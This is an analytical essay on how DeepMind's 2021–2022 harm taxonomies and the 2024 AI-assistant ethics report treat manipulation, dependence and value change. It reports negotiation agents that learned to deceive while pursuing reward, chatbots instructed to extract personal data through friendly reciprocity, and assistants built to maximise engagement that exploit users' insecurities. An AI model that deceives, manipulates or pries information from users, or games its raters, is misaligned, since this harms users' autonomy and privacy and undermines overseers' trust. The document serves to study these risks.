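# Manipulation, dependence and value change in DeepMind's language-model harm taxonomies

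## The two documents and how they sort harms

A harm taxonomy groups the ways a technology can do harm according to a stated principle, such as the cause or type of damage. In December 2021, researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published one for language models, followed by a shorter, peer-reviewed version in June 2022. In April 2024 the laboratory, by then named Google DeepMind, published a book-length report on the ethics of AI assistants. These texts cover subjects from carbon emissions to copyright, and some of the harms they describe concern the mind of a person who talks with a machine. The machine may manipulate the person, the person may come to depend on it, and the person's values may shift over time.

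The 2021 taxonomy and the 2024 report sort harms very differently. Readers often take both to be about harm to individual users and not about catastrophe, and how accurate that is depends partly on how each document sorts them.

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Engineers train it on huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, until it can estimate which word comes next. After "she poured the tea into the", for example, "cup" is more likely than "cupboard". The model produces text by repeatedly choosing a word at random according to these probabilities. A conversational agent uses a language model to hold a dialogue with a person. An AI assistant also acts for the person, for instance by finding a restaurant, checking the calendar and booking the table.

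### Six areas and 21 risks

The 2021 list comes from *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a paper with 23 authors, all affiliated with DeepMind. They began in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their evidence came from models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 and DeepMind's own Gopher. Only a few research groups and application developers had direct access to models like these, and Weidinger and colleagues give this as one reason why so much of the responsibility for assessing the risks fell on the laboratories.

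They collected risks from research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies, from news reports, and from the work of civil society organisations, and added some from their own experience. They sorted the resulting 21 risks into six areas.

The first area, discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, has four risks, which arise because a model reproduces the unjust or abusive language in its training text. The second, information hazards, has three risks, in which the model reveals true information that is private or dangerous. The third, misinformation, has three risks and covers false or poor information. The fourth, malicious uses, has four risks, which require a person who intends harm. The fifth, human-computer interaction harms, has three risks and applies specifically to conversational agents. The sixth covers four effects of wide adoption, including energy use,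 worse jobs and unequal access to the technology.

A summary table near the front lists how harm comes about in each area (the mechanism) and the types of harm that follow. For the human-computer interaction area, the mechanism is just that an application engages its user in conversation. The types of harm include unsafe use by people who trust the system too much, psychological vulnerability, loss of privacy, and stereotypes that spread through product design.

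These mechanisms are of different kinds, so the same harm can appear in two areas. Misinformation depends on the content of the output, malicious use on the intention of the person behind it, and human-computer interaction harm on the form of the exchange. Manipulation is therefore a malicious use when a fraudster plans it, and a human-computer interaction harm when it arises from the conversation itself.

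Within the areas, most entries present a problem, then examples, then further considerations. Seventeen of the 21 open with a short sample dialogue. In one, a user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision, and the system replies that the user is probably hungover; a footnote explains that these are symptoms of an aneurysm. Sixteen of the dialogues are invented, and one comes from a published study of anti-Muslim bias. The risks in the last area have no dialogue because, as the authors note, environmental and economic effects do not fit a question-and-answer format.

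The paper by Weidinger and colleagues runs to some sixty pages before the appendix, but its scope is limited. It covers the operation of language models and mostly leaves out their training. It does not compare benefits with risks, and it sets aside dangers that depend on capabilities several years away. Its 21 entries describe what could go wrong and roughly why, but it does not rank them by severity.

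### Tracing a risk to its origin

The sorting is meant to help people who build these systems find where in a model's development or use a risk begins, since they may be able to intervene there. Leaks of private data, for example, begin with private data in the training set, so the people who assemble the set can remove it. Engineers can also train the model with differential privacy, a family of methods that limit how much anyone can infer about a single person from the data, and the company can restrict who uses the model and for what.

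Weidinger and colleagues note that a harm is sometimes easier to fix downstream than at its origin, and that some problems are too large for any one laboratory. For example, a product designer can stop a conversational agent from presenting itself as female and submissive. Misinformation depends partly on the state of public debate, so it also calls for action by governments and civil society. Reducing one harm can also worsen another, as when methods that reduced toxic language made models perform worse for some social groups.

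For manipulation and dependence, though, the idea yields little. The authors' discussion of origins covers:

- the choice of training data
- the model's robustness against leaks
- the formal structure of training
- computing cost
- intentional use
- access to applications

None of these passages covers the human-computer interaction area. The abstract covers it in one sentence, which attributes such risks partly to the training objectives of conversational agents and partly to product design. This explanation is plausible but very broad. "Product design" could mean a chatbot's name or the engagement metric a company tries to raise, and someone trying to prevent dependence would need to know which.

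### Observed and anticipated risks

The 2021 taxonomy also labels each risk "observed" or "anticipated". Observed risks are well-documented problems that need a mitigation strategy, while anticipated risks need further analysis to establish how likely they are and under what circumstances they matter. Eleven risks are observed and ten are anticipated. Every entry on discrimination and misinformation is observed, and every malicious use is anticipated. In the human-computer interaction area, only the entry on gender and ethnic stereotypes is observed, based on studies of existing voice assistants. The entries on manipulation and overreliance (trusting or using a system more than its abilities warrant) are both anticipated.

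The label "anticipated" reflects how little research existed, not a judgment that the harms were unlikely. Most chatbots and voice assistants in 2021 did not run on language models, and specialists in human-computer interaction had little access to powerful models. Weidinger and colleagues call the research on human interaction with language-model agents sparse.

The labels became more important in the revision, which the same 23 people prepared for FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) describe a two-step method. They first held horizon-scanning workshops, where DeepMind researchers from different disciplines tried to identify problems before they appeared. They then reviewed the literature to deepen the analysis and check for gaps, reading philosophy, political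 science and gender studies alongside technical benchmarks, policy papers and news articles. The review matters because everyone at the workshops worked for one AI company. They also suggest interviews and case studies as ways to extend the list of risks.

In the revision, a risk is "observed" if there is evidence of it in language models. Observed risks get full entries with evidence and possible mitigations, while anticipated risks are outlined more coarsely. Manipulation got its own heading in 2022, but only a single paragraph because it was classed as an anticipated risk.

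In the later paper, Weidinger and colleagues also merged three entries on private and sensitive information into two, and folded the one on unethical or illegal acts by users into the entry on material harm from bad information. The abstract still gives the total as twenty-one, although the text has twenty headed entries. Disinformation moved from anticipated to observed, as they had expected risks to do as evidence came in. Unequal access to the technology moved from observed to anticipated. The stricter definition may explain that change, but they do not comment on it. Either way, the labels depend on a judgement about what counts as evidence, and that judgement changed within months.

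### From language models to assistants

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) shift the focus to systems that do things for people. They count Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini models and Inflection's Pi among the earliest examples. The report has 57 authors, most of them at Google DeepMind or Google Research, with others from universities including Edinburgh, Oxford and Delft. Eleven of them also worked on the 2021 taxonomy, which had 23 authors. Iason Gabriel, listed last on the earlier paper, leads the later one.

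"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. "Agent" means something that can perceive its surroundings and act on them towards a goal with some independence; the term does not imply that it has beliefs or desires. The assistant's independence is limited because the user sets the goals. Acting in line with expectations means avoiding surprises, so an assistant should check with the user before it takes an unusual step.

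Gabriel and colleagues chose this wording to be useful in ethical debate, not to capture how people ordinarily use the term. Two of their choices bear on manipulation and dependence. First, the definition is functional. It depends on what a system is supposed to do, so an assistant that fails at its job is still an assistant. Second, the definition contains no moral condition. If it had required assistants to promote a user's well-being or autonomy, a system that manipulated its user might not have counted as an assistant, and the report would then not have covered it.

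*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* calls its approach "sociotechnical speculative ethics". It is speculative because much of the technology did not yet exist when the paper was written, although the speculation is meant to rest on the best available evidence. "Sociotechnical" means that the paper examines the system together with the people who use it and the institutions around it. The paper argues that if everyone waits until the effects are certain, it will probably be too late to change course. It acknowledges that many of its claims are therefore conjectures, and that a text written mainly by subject experts is likely to have blind spots, which experiments and the participation of other groups could help to correct.

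The report has twenty chapters in six parts. After the introduction come:

- a part on the technology
- one on value alignment (whether a system acts as the people it affects would want), safety and misuse
- one on the interaction between a person and an assistant
- one on society
- a conclusion

The part on interaction contains most of the material on manipulation and dependence. Its chapter on influence describes different ways of changing what a person thinks or does, then covers when they are permissible, how an assistant might use them, and what harm could result. The chapter on anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to non-human things, draws on experience with earlier interactive systems to map the risks of human-like design. The chapter on appropriate relationships discusses where a relationship with an assistant might violate the values people expect of good human relationships,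 such as care and autonomy. Its risks include exploiting emotional dependence, where a user needs the system for comfort or companionship, and creating material dependence, where a user relies on it for practical tasks.

### Comparing a list with a set of essays

These chapters do not form a single numbered list. The chapter on influence contains five modes of influence, seven mechanisms and five kinds of harm, and Gabriel and colleagues present the modes as useful distinctions that may overlap, not as a definitive taxonomy. Topics also recur across chapters. For instance, the influence chapter covers the manipulation of voters, and the misinformation chapter covers covert attempts to sway public opinion.

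The discussion of harms from influence also has no equivalent of the 2021 labels. One paragraph covers both an experiment in which language models swayed people's views on policy and a conjecture about the loss of cultural knowledge. To compare the two documents, readers therefore have to start with a harm, look for it across several chapters, and work out separately how much evidence there was for it.

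The table below is a reconstruction of that sort and includes two new terms. Value lock-in occurs when a technology embeds the norms of one community or period, making them harder to change. Self-actualisation harm is damage to a person's ability to pursue a personally fulfilling life.

| | 2021 taxonomy | 2022 revision | 2024 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Human-computer interaction harms, together with exploitation of trust; also malicious uses (both anticipated) | Human-computer interaction harms, under its own heading; also malicious uses (both anticipated) | Chapter on influence; also malicious uses and misinformation |
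| Dependence | Human-computer interaction harms, as overreliance (anticipated) | Human-computer interaction harms, as overreliance (anticipated) | Chapter on appropriate relationships, as emotional and material dependence; also influence, as overreliance |
| Value change | No entry of its own; value lock-in appears under exclusionary norms (observed) | No entry of its own; value lock-in appears under exclusionary norms (observed) | No chapter of its own; partly under self-actualisation harms in the chapter on influence |

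## Manipulation in the 2021 taxonomy and its 2022 revision

In the 2021 taxonomy, Weidinger and colleagues spread manipulation over three of their six areas rather than giving it a single entry. Malicious uses covers people who use a language model to target victims. Misinformation covers advice from a model that leads a user into wrong or illegal acts. Human-computer interaction harms covers conversational agents that exploit their users' trust.

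Manipulation also appears briefly among the information hazards, in an example where a user asks which members of parliament would be most likely to take a bribe in return for passing a law. A model that could infer the correct answer from voting records and other data would help the user pick a target.

### Finding the message that works

The malicious-use entry covers fraud, scams and "more targeted manipulation". In its sample dialogue, a user tells the model to pose as a relative and get someone's bank details by email. The model writes to a woman called Susan and suggests that the family pool money for a birthday present, perhaps concert tickets, without yet requesting any bank details.

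Mass email is already cheap, so Weidinger and colleagues expect language models to produce savings later in the scam. Most scams at the time opened with an automated message and switched to a human once the victim replied. A model that could continue the conversation for a few rounds would identify the gullible respondents before a human had to spend time on them.

A scammer could also fine-tune a model on one person's messages and use it to impersonate them, writing to their colleagues or relatives in their style. Less obviously, the scammer could use the model to predict how that person would respond, testing many messages on it and sending the real person the one that gets the desired reply.

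Weidinger and colleagues compare this to an attack on a neural network whose inner workings are hidden. The attacker builds a similar network, finds inputs that fool it, and tries them on the original. They worry not only about crime but also about election campaigns, which could tailor their messages to individual voters in the same way. They see this as a threat to personal autonomy and public debate.

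### Advice that leads to harm

The sample dialogue in the misinformation area begins with a user complaining of constant fights with their wife. The model replies with invented findings from "recent research", claiming that "physical escalation" helps in 65% of cases and that the couples were happier over the next five years. Weidinger and colleagues consider cases like this, where the user had no harmful intent at the start, especially pernicious. They expect the problem mainly where people treat the system as a trusted assistant or an authority.

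This is the only one of the three entries labeled "observed", but the evidence for that label is thin. It consists of tests in which models judged ethical questions badly. For example, GPT-3 did only slightly better than chance at matching descriptions of actions, such as returning extra change to a shop clerk, with virtues like honesty. The entry doesn't cite any case in which someone did something wrong because a model recommended it.

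It's also unclear whether this is manipulation. The invented study gives the user a reason to act, which the user can weigh even though it is false. One could call that manipulation, deception or very bad advice. The summary table refers to "nudging or advising" users, as if the difference did not matter much.

### The dinner question

The entry on exploiting trust is the most relevant to ordinary use, because the harm it describes can occur without a criminal or a false statement. In its two-line sample dialogue, a user asks what to cook for dinner, and the agent answers that it depends on the user's mood and asks how the user is feeling today.

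The dialogue stops there, before any harm occurs. The question is friendly and has a plausible purpose, since mood affects what people want to eat. Suppose the user replies that it has been a miserable week and the flat feels empty. A recipe search would not have collected that information. The system's operator can use it to suggest a comforting soup, but can also store it, pass it on for surveillance, or use it to make an application more addictive.

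A filter that checks each message for false or toxic content would let the agent's question through. The same question can be harmless or harmful depending on what happens to the answer, which an outsider can't see by reading the conversation.

Weidinger and colleagues offer two explanations for why people might confide in a machine. Some users may take the agent to be human-like and trust it as they would a person. Others may open up because it isn't a person and won't judge them. For the second, they quote Alison Darcy, founder of the mental health company Woebot, who argues that removing the human removes the stigma. If both explanations are right, designers who make an agent sound more mechanical might reduce misplaced trust in some users but make others feel safer about disclosing secrets.

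A speaker can influence what someone thinks about, believes or does by choosing the themes of a conversation or how to frame a debate, and the person may not notice. An agent could also use these techniques to steer conversations toward topics on which people reveal more.

The heading of this entry mentions exploiting trust, nudging and manipulation. A narrower title, about exploiting trust "to obtain private information", appears in the summary table, the list of risks at the start of the area, and a cross-reference in the fraud entry. The summary table never uses the word "manipulation", and shortens even the fraud entry to "fraud and impersonation scams".

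The category probably began as a privacy risk and got its wider heading later, although Weidinger and colleagues do not say so. They mostly treat nudging as a way to extract information, which fits this reading. The difference matters because a company can reduce a privacy risk by collecting less data and deleting it sooner, but neither step would stop an agent from steering its user's choices during a single conversation.

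### Two definitions of nudging

Weidinger and colleagues give two definitions of nudging in a footnote. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term, define a nudge as any feature of the way choices are presented that changes people's behaviour predictably, without forbidding an option or significantly changing the economic incentives. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch describe nudging as the "use of flaws in human judgment and choice to influence people's behavior".

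The footnote's two definitions aren't equivalent, although it introduces the second as a simpler way of putting the first. If an agent accurately mentions that one recipe takes ten minutes and another takes two hours, this will predictably change what tired people cook. That arguably meets Thaler and Sunstein's definition but not Hausman and Welch's, because it doesn't rely on any flaw in people's judgment. Under the wider definition, nudging includes a lot of ordinary helpfulness, whereas under the narrower one every nudge takes advantage of a weakness, even if the result is good for the person.

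Weidinger and colleagues write that nudging can be an ethical and safety hazard where it is opaque to the user, is unintended, or leads to harm. Any one of these conditions is enough. They don't explain whose intention counts, but they probably mean the developer's, since an agent trained to reach some goal might pick up tactics that nobody planned. They also don't specify how large a harm has to be, so it is unclear whether an evening wasted on a chatbot would qualify.

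### What the evidence showed in 2021

The main evidence that an agent might learn such tactics was already four years old. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory had trained small neural networks to bargain in English (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017). Two players had to split a set of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. Each player knew only what the items were worth to them, and the whole set was worth ten points to each player. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

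The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between paid online workers. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily, so they tried two ways of making it pursue a higher score. One was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model practised by negotiating against a fixed copy of the imitation model. The other was to have the model plan ahead. Before each turn, it generated ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the message with the best expected score.

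That score is the average of r(o) × p(o | x) over the simulated conversations, where o is a division of the items, r(o) is the number of points it is worth to the agent, and p(o | x) is the probability the model gives to that division after the conversation x. The score includes the probability because players who recorded different deals got zero points.

The workers had mostly been honest, so a model that only imitated them gave deceptive messages a low probability. Choosing messages by their expected score removed this protection. In one negotiation with a person, the two hats were worth five points each to the agent, and the books and ball nothing. The agent began by asking for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it conceded the worthless books, kept both hats, and scored ten out of ten. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases of this feigned interest, which had emerged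 "without any explicit human design".

This is good evidence that training for a goal can produce deceit as a by-product, but weaker evidence about conversational agents and their users. Bluffing is normal in bargaining, and the agent exploited the other player's ignorance rather than any trust in a helpful assistant. The human players had been told they were dealing with other humans. Weidinger and colleagues conclude, with suitable caution, that agents trained in a more targeted way might learn to nudge or deceive.

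They are less careful when they cite the experiment a second time, to support the idea that a swindler could rehearse on a simulated victim. They say the models were trained on a person's chat history and could predict that person's replies with some accuracy. But Lewis and colleagues pooled negotiations from many workers, so their model learned to reply like a typical negotiator rather than a particular person.

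Judging by the scores, rehearsal also has limits. The agent that combined both methods averaged 8.3 points to its partner's 4.2 against the imitation model, and 94% of negotiations ended in a deal. Against people, it averaged 4.6 to their 4.2, and only 57% ended in a deal. Many people chose to leave with nothing rather than give in to a stubborn partner, a tendency the imitation model had not captured. A modern model would imitate people far better than a small network from 2017, but the swindler's plan would still work only as well as the simulation predicted the real victim's behavior.

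Weidinger and colleagues support the claim that people confide in human-like machines with an experiment in which participants disclosed more to a "human-like" chatbot than to a "machine-like" one. Participants saw the human-like chatbot as more like a person, and this was associated with fewer worries about privacy. Weidinger and colleagues don't mention that the experiment also included an ordinary website, which participants found just as human-like as the human-like chatbot. Participants did not disclose more to that chatbot than to the website. The experiment suggests that people may disclose more to a chatbot when it seems more human-like, but it doesn't establish that they disclose more in a conversation than on a web page.

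They also cite research finding that people more often accepted intrusive behaviour from customer service chatbots they found helpful. If that generalises, an agent could gain access to private information just by being helpful.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tests the dinner question more directly. In its experiment, researchers instructed chatbots built on language models to collect details such as a user's name, age, job and hobbies. Participants very rarely disclosed such details to a benign chatbot. The most successful strategy was reciprocity, or give and take. Asking openly worked less well because people often found the requests irrelevant, abrupt or too sensitive. Participants saw the reciprocal chatbots as less risky than the more open ones. They trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the benign one and were no more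 likely to give them false information.

This supports the idea that a friendly exchange can extract information without raising suspicion. The conversation would look the same to the user whether someone had told the agent to extract information, as the researchers did here, or the agent had learned to do so in training.

### A separate entry in 2022

In the revision, Weidinger and colleagues split the entry on trust in two. One entry keeps the privacy risk, and the other, under its own heading, covers how human-like interaction may create more opportunities for "user nudging, deception or manipulation". The split offsets one of the two entries lost to mergers elsewhere.

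According to the new entry, people show well-known cognitive biases in conversation, and an agent may learn to trigger them in pursuit of some objective. This can happen even when users know they are talking to a machine, because people still respond socially to human-like chatbots. The entry cites the negotiation experiment again, this time as evidence that agents could "in principle" learn such techniques.

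The 2022 entry is an improvement. It no longer treats manipulation mainly as a means of obtaining private information, so it could cover an agent that collects no data. Its explanation is also more specific, since it identifies a weakness in the user and a reason training might lead an agent to exploit it.

The 2022 revision, however, is far shorter and drops much of the detail, including the definitions of nudging, the three conditions for concern, the dinner dialogue and the simulated victim. The fraud entry still has "targeted manipulation" in its heading, but its text covers only impersonation, email scams and cheating in exams. The entry on material harm no longer mentions trusted assistants and now gives only one sentence to the risk of leading users into unethical acts.

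The revision's overview table still omits manipulation from the types of harm for human-computer interaction, though it includes the risk that people may be "deceived or made vulnerable" by talking with a powerful agent. The only technical remedies it lists for this area are more inclusive product design and a choice of voices, including non-gendered ones. These might help against stereotypes but would do nothing to stop an agent from exploiting its user's biases.

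### The missing definition and test

Neither version defines manipulation or gives a test to separate it from acceptable influence. Three more conversations about dinner illustrate the problem:

- An agent lists a vegetable curry first because the user has said they want to eat less meat.
- An agent remarks that the user's children will be so disappointed by another takeaway.
- An agent recommends a sponsor's ready meal just after the user mentions feeling low.

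Under the 2021 taxonomy's three conditions, the curry could count as a hazard because the user may not notice the ordering, even though it serves the user's own goal. The remark about the children might not count, because it is open, may be deliberate and might lead to a healthier dinner. Yet many people would call it manipulative because it works through guilt. Whether the ready meal counts depends on whether the user knows about the sponsor and whether an unnecessary purchase is a harm. The 2022 text helps even less, since it refers only to biases that an agent could exploit.

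The 2021 taxonomy doesn't define manipulation. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) had proposed a working definition nine months earlier, and four of its six authors went on to work on the taxonomy, which cites the paper without using the definition. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and a broad list of risks can't settle every disputed concept. That is a reasonable defence of the omission, but the taxonomy could still have adopted the working definition.

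The gap matters in practice because evaluators must decide what to look for before they can measure a harm. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) collected all the tests they knew of for social and ethical risks from generative AI, up to October 2023. Their list of harms has an area for "human autonomy and integrity" instead of the earlier one for human-computer interaction. It covers systems that compromise people's agency or get around meaningful human control. The area is now named for what the harm damages rather than the channel through which it arrives.

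Weidinger and colleagues' example for this area is an AI system that becomes a person's trusted partner and uses the rapport to nudge them into unsafe behaviour. The example combines trust, nudging and a harmful act, which the 2021 taxonomy had split between two areas. But they found few tests for harms of this kind. Few of the tests they collected, for any risk, looked at what happened when a person used the system. Most examined only its capabilities, and a test of that kind would find nothing wrong with an agent that asks how the user is feeling today.

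## How the 2024 report tells manipulation from persuasion, deception, coercion and exploitation

Chapter 9 of the 2024 report defines manipulation, which the 2021 taxonomy did not do. Its ten authors include Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology who had already published an argument against a popular view of manipulation. The chapter covers five ways an AI assistant might change what a person believes, feels or does.

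### Five modes of influence

Rational persuasion means influencing people by appealing to their capacity to reason. For example, an assistant might persuade a user to exercise by explaining the benefits for the heart. Gabriel and colleagues consider rational persuasion generally unproblematic because it respects the user's autonomy, but they say it can still do harm. They treat advice on life-changing choices, such as becoming a parent, as a special case.

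In a footnote, Gabriel and colleagues doubt that giving someone a false reason counts as rational persuasion. If someone proposes a trip to the beach because the weather is nice, when it is pouring, the listener can weigh what they said, but it only looks like a reason. The same argument applies to the chatbot in the 2021 taxonomy that cites invented research in favour of violence at home. Its advice is probably not rational persuasion, however carefully the user thinks it over.

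Manipulation typically "bypasses" a person's rational capacities. The manipulator might misrepresent information or exploit biases and mental shortcuts, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making. In the chapter's example, a fitness assistant trained to maximise engagement withholds information about the risks of excessive exercise and exploits the user's worries about their body with a pop-up that reads "keep working out to make sure you're date ready". The user keeps exercising and gets injured.

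Deception aims to make someone form a false belief. The concept is hard to apply to language models, which often produce falsehoods but do not obviously intend anyone to believe them. Gabriel and colleagues note that an assistant built to satisfy its user may still say things that make it seem more helpful than it is. They also mention research that defines intention in a way that could apply to such systems.

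The 2024 report follows the philosopher Allen Wood on coercion. A coerced person does something they chose not to do, or does it because they had "no acceptable alternative". According to the report, physical coercion was beyond AI systems for the time being, but blackmail and threats were not, and financial systems might be able to make credible threats.

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Suppose a traveller with plenty of water meets someone dying of thirst in the desert and charges a high price for a drink. The sale leaves both of them better off, but it is still exploitative because the seller profits unfairly from the buyer's plight. Gabriel and colleagues also borrow the example of an online casino that uses betting patterns to predict which customers are addicted, and offers them a free bet whenever their cursor movements suggest they are about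 to leave.

One act can belong to several modes. The fitness assistant hides a risk, which may leave the user with a false belief, and it also takes advantage of an insecurity. Some philosophers treat deception as a kind of manipulation, while others do the reverse. The terms are also vague. Coercion involves "irresistible incentives", but many incentives are hard to classify as resistible or irresistible. Gabriel and colleagues leave these questions open. This matters little when deciding what an assistant should be allowed to do, since an act can be objectionable under two names. It matters more when counting incidents, because two people might classify the same conversation differently.

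### A label without a verdict

Gabriel and colleagues choose non-moralised accounts of all five modes. On these accounts, calling an act manipulative describes how it works and leaves open whether it is permissible, so two people can agree about what an assistant did but disagree about whether it should have done it. Some philosophers instead hold a "moralised" account of manipulation, on which the fact that an act is manipulative always counts morally against it.

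The report does not quite keep to this. It defines exploitation as taking *unfair* advantage, and unfairness is a moral notion. Soon after defining manipulation, it also describes "such manipulation" as morally problematic, at least because it fails to respect the user's autonomy. That phrase may refer only to the covert and self-serving kind just described, in which case there is no contradiction, but the conflict in the definition of exploitation is harder to resolve.

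### Three marks of manipulation

The 2024 report calls this covert and self-serving kind of manipulation a "particularly salient scenario". In it, an assistant subverts the user's deliberation, does so without transparency, and could reasonably be expected to produce an outcome that favours the AI, its designers or a third party. The report treats only the effect on reasoning as central to manipulation, and qualifies even that, so these three features together are not its definition.

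When the fitness assistant hides the risk of injury, the user reasons normally but from poor information, so "degrade" describes the effect better than "bypass". But some ways of moving people without engaging their reason aren't manipulation. A cheerful voice or a photograph of the finished dish can make someone want to cook, and few people would object. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, makes a similar complaint about Cass Sunstein's account, on which an act is manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage the target's capacity for reflection.

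A program may have no interests, so an outcome that favours the AI probably means one that is rewarded in training, since the chapter warns elsewhere that a badly aligned system could earn more reward by manipulating the people who rate it. The test is what one could reasonably expect to happen, so the AI doesn't have to be scheming. Manipulation may result from a poorly chosen training objective, or from a design meant to keep people engaged.

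But a one-sided outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An assistant that frightens a smoker with made-up statistics may benefit only the smoker, and a bookshop's assistant that gives honest reasons for buying a book still makes money for the shop.

These marks help classify the dinner conversations that the 2021 taxonomy could not. Recommending a sponsor's ready meal just after the user mentions feeling low has all three marks, provided the user doesn't know about the sponsor. Putting a vegetable curry at the top of the list for a user who wants to eat less meat has one or two at most. The remark about the disappointed children is harder to classify, because the user can see what the agent is doing and the agent's makers gain nothing. Counting it as manipulation would mean that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden.

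### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Many writers think manipulation has to be hidden. Klenk's main opponents, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, include this in their definition and hold that manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware of it.

Klenk replies with examples, some borrowed from other philosophers. A father who thinks New York is dangerous repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. An employee drinks in front of a recovering alcoholic who is competing with him for a promotion, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and does not hide his aim. A marketing expert approaching her thirtieth birthday sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows precisely how the targeting works and who profits, but she starts to wonder whether she should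 have children after all.

Klenk also has a more general argument that doesn't rely on intuitions about cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices. Suppose a car dealer tries to sell a more expensive model by asking what the buyer's colleagues would think if they saw the buyer in it, and the buyer sees through the trick. On the hidden-influence view, the dealer hasn't manipulated anyone, so whether manipulation occurs depends on how alert or lucky the buyer is. Klenk thinks this shifts responsibility onto victims, and might encourage governments to educate the public when they should be regulating manipulators.

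Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would cover the car dealer, but not the father or the rival employee, who aren't trying to hide anything.

Gabriel and colleagues respond to Klenk's paper in a footnote. They claim only that covertness is a common or especially noticeable aspect of manipulation, and treat it as neither necessary nor sufficient. They thus concede the point to Klenk, who co-wrote the chapter.

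This concession creates a problem, which Klenk himself identifies. Secrecy had made it easy to tell manipulation from related kinds of influence. Without it, people who see the influence seem to go along either willingly, which makes it hard to explain what is wrong, or unwillingly, which makes the influence look like coercion. Klenk calls this the demarcation dilemma and thinks a theory of manipulation needs an answer to it. The chapter doesn't offer one, though the problem is less pressing because its categories can overlap.

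Klenk's own view is that manipulation is "careless" influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons they may have to do so. The father counts as a manipulator if he would have used guilt whether or not it taught his daughter anything about New York. Klenk now calls this the indifference view, and explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" made people think of someone lazy, although a manipulator may plan with great care.

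Klenk's account of manipulation is broad. It covers parents who coax small children, and officials who design nudges because nudges work better than explanations. Klenk accepts this because his account, like the chapter's, does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and he suspects that it is often permissible.

The indifference view fits AI assistants fairly well. A system trained only to maximise engagement will favour messages that keep people engaged, whether or not they inform anyone. This can happen without anyone at the company wishing users harm or hiding anything from them. The view also suggests testing whether an assistant recommends a product as strongly to users it doesn't suit as to users it does. If so, its recommendations don't depend on whether users have good reason to choose the product.

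### Hard cases

The table below applies the three marks to five cases. Several of the entries are judgement calls.

| | Bypasses or degrades reasoning | Hidden from the person | Favours someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness assistant that stays silent about injuries | Yes | Yes | Yes, the developer |
| Father's guilt trip | Arguably | No | Partly, since he worries less |
| Road markings that slow drivers down | Yes | Usually | No |
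| Nudge that the user asked for | Sometimes | Not when the user sets it up | No |
| True but selective claims | Yes | Yes | Often |

The road markings come from another of the chapter's footnotes. On German motorways, painted lines get closer together as a hazard approaches, so that a driver at a steady speed feels the car accelerating and instinctively slows down. Few drivers work out why. The lines bypass reasoning as clearly as anything in the chapter, and Klenk's view would probably also count them as manipulative, since they work whether or not anyone learns about the hazard. Gabriel and colleagues call the example "purportedly benign" and attach it to the remark that people may gain materially while losing autonomy. A non-moralised account allows one to say that the road authority manipulates drivers and is right to do so, a claim that would seem contradictory only to someone with a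 moralised concept of manipulation.

A nudge that the user requests seems easier to judge until the user changes their mind. Suppose a user asks an assistant to make ordering a takeaway tedious after ten at night, and to mention the house deposit each time. The reminder may work through guilt, but the user knowingly chose it. Gabriel and colleagues find it entirely plausible that assistants may use commitment devices of this kind for fitness or financial goals. If the same user later that night tells the assistant to drop the reminders and order a pizza, refusing would respect the earlier wish but override the later one, and Chapter 9 contains no rule for choosing between them.

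Gabriel and colleagues illustrate selective truth with another version of the fitness assistant. It truthfully claims to optimise for the user's health, without saying that it also optimises for engagement, and so leaves the user with a false picture. They conclude that transparency supports rational persuasion only to the extent that it is "full and non-selective".

Nobody could meet that standard literally. An assistant that suggests three restaurants leaves out hundreds, and a complete account of why it chose those three would be impractically long. A more workable standard would require an assistant to disclose whatever would probably change the user's decision, such as a payment from one of the restaurants.

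### Judging an act of influence

The label given to an act of influence doesn't determine whether it is acceptable, so Gabriel and colleagues need another way to decide. They start from three values. Harm is a setback to someone's legitimate interests, autonomy is roughly the capacity to direct oneself, and dignity is the worth that all human beings share equally. They then list six features that bear on an act's moral status, which can be applied to the casino example.

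The casino's *intent* counts against it even if nobody there wants to harm gamblers, because indifference to their interests is enough. *Success* matters because an offer that a gambler ignores does no harm. But people act for many reasons, so it may be impossible to establish what caused a given bet, and under the 2024 report a likelihood of success can be enough to cause concern. *Opacity* comes in degrees. A gambler may know that casinos hand out free bets without knowing that this one appeared because the cursor moved.

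*Power* matters most when one party threatens another, though a weaker party may also comply just to stay in the stronger party's favour. Cases also differ in *who benefits*. A casino gains at the gambler's expense, while an erratic chatbot may influence people without benefiting anyone.

The relationship between the two parties is the feature that matters most for assistants. People expect advertisers to push products and mostly don't mind, but the same pitch from a friend or a therapist would feel like a betrayal. An assistant might recommend a mattress, listen to the user describe a divorce and discuss their insomnia in one evening, and the user has no settled expectations about which role it is playing.

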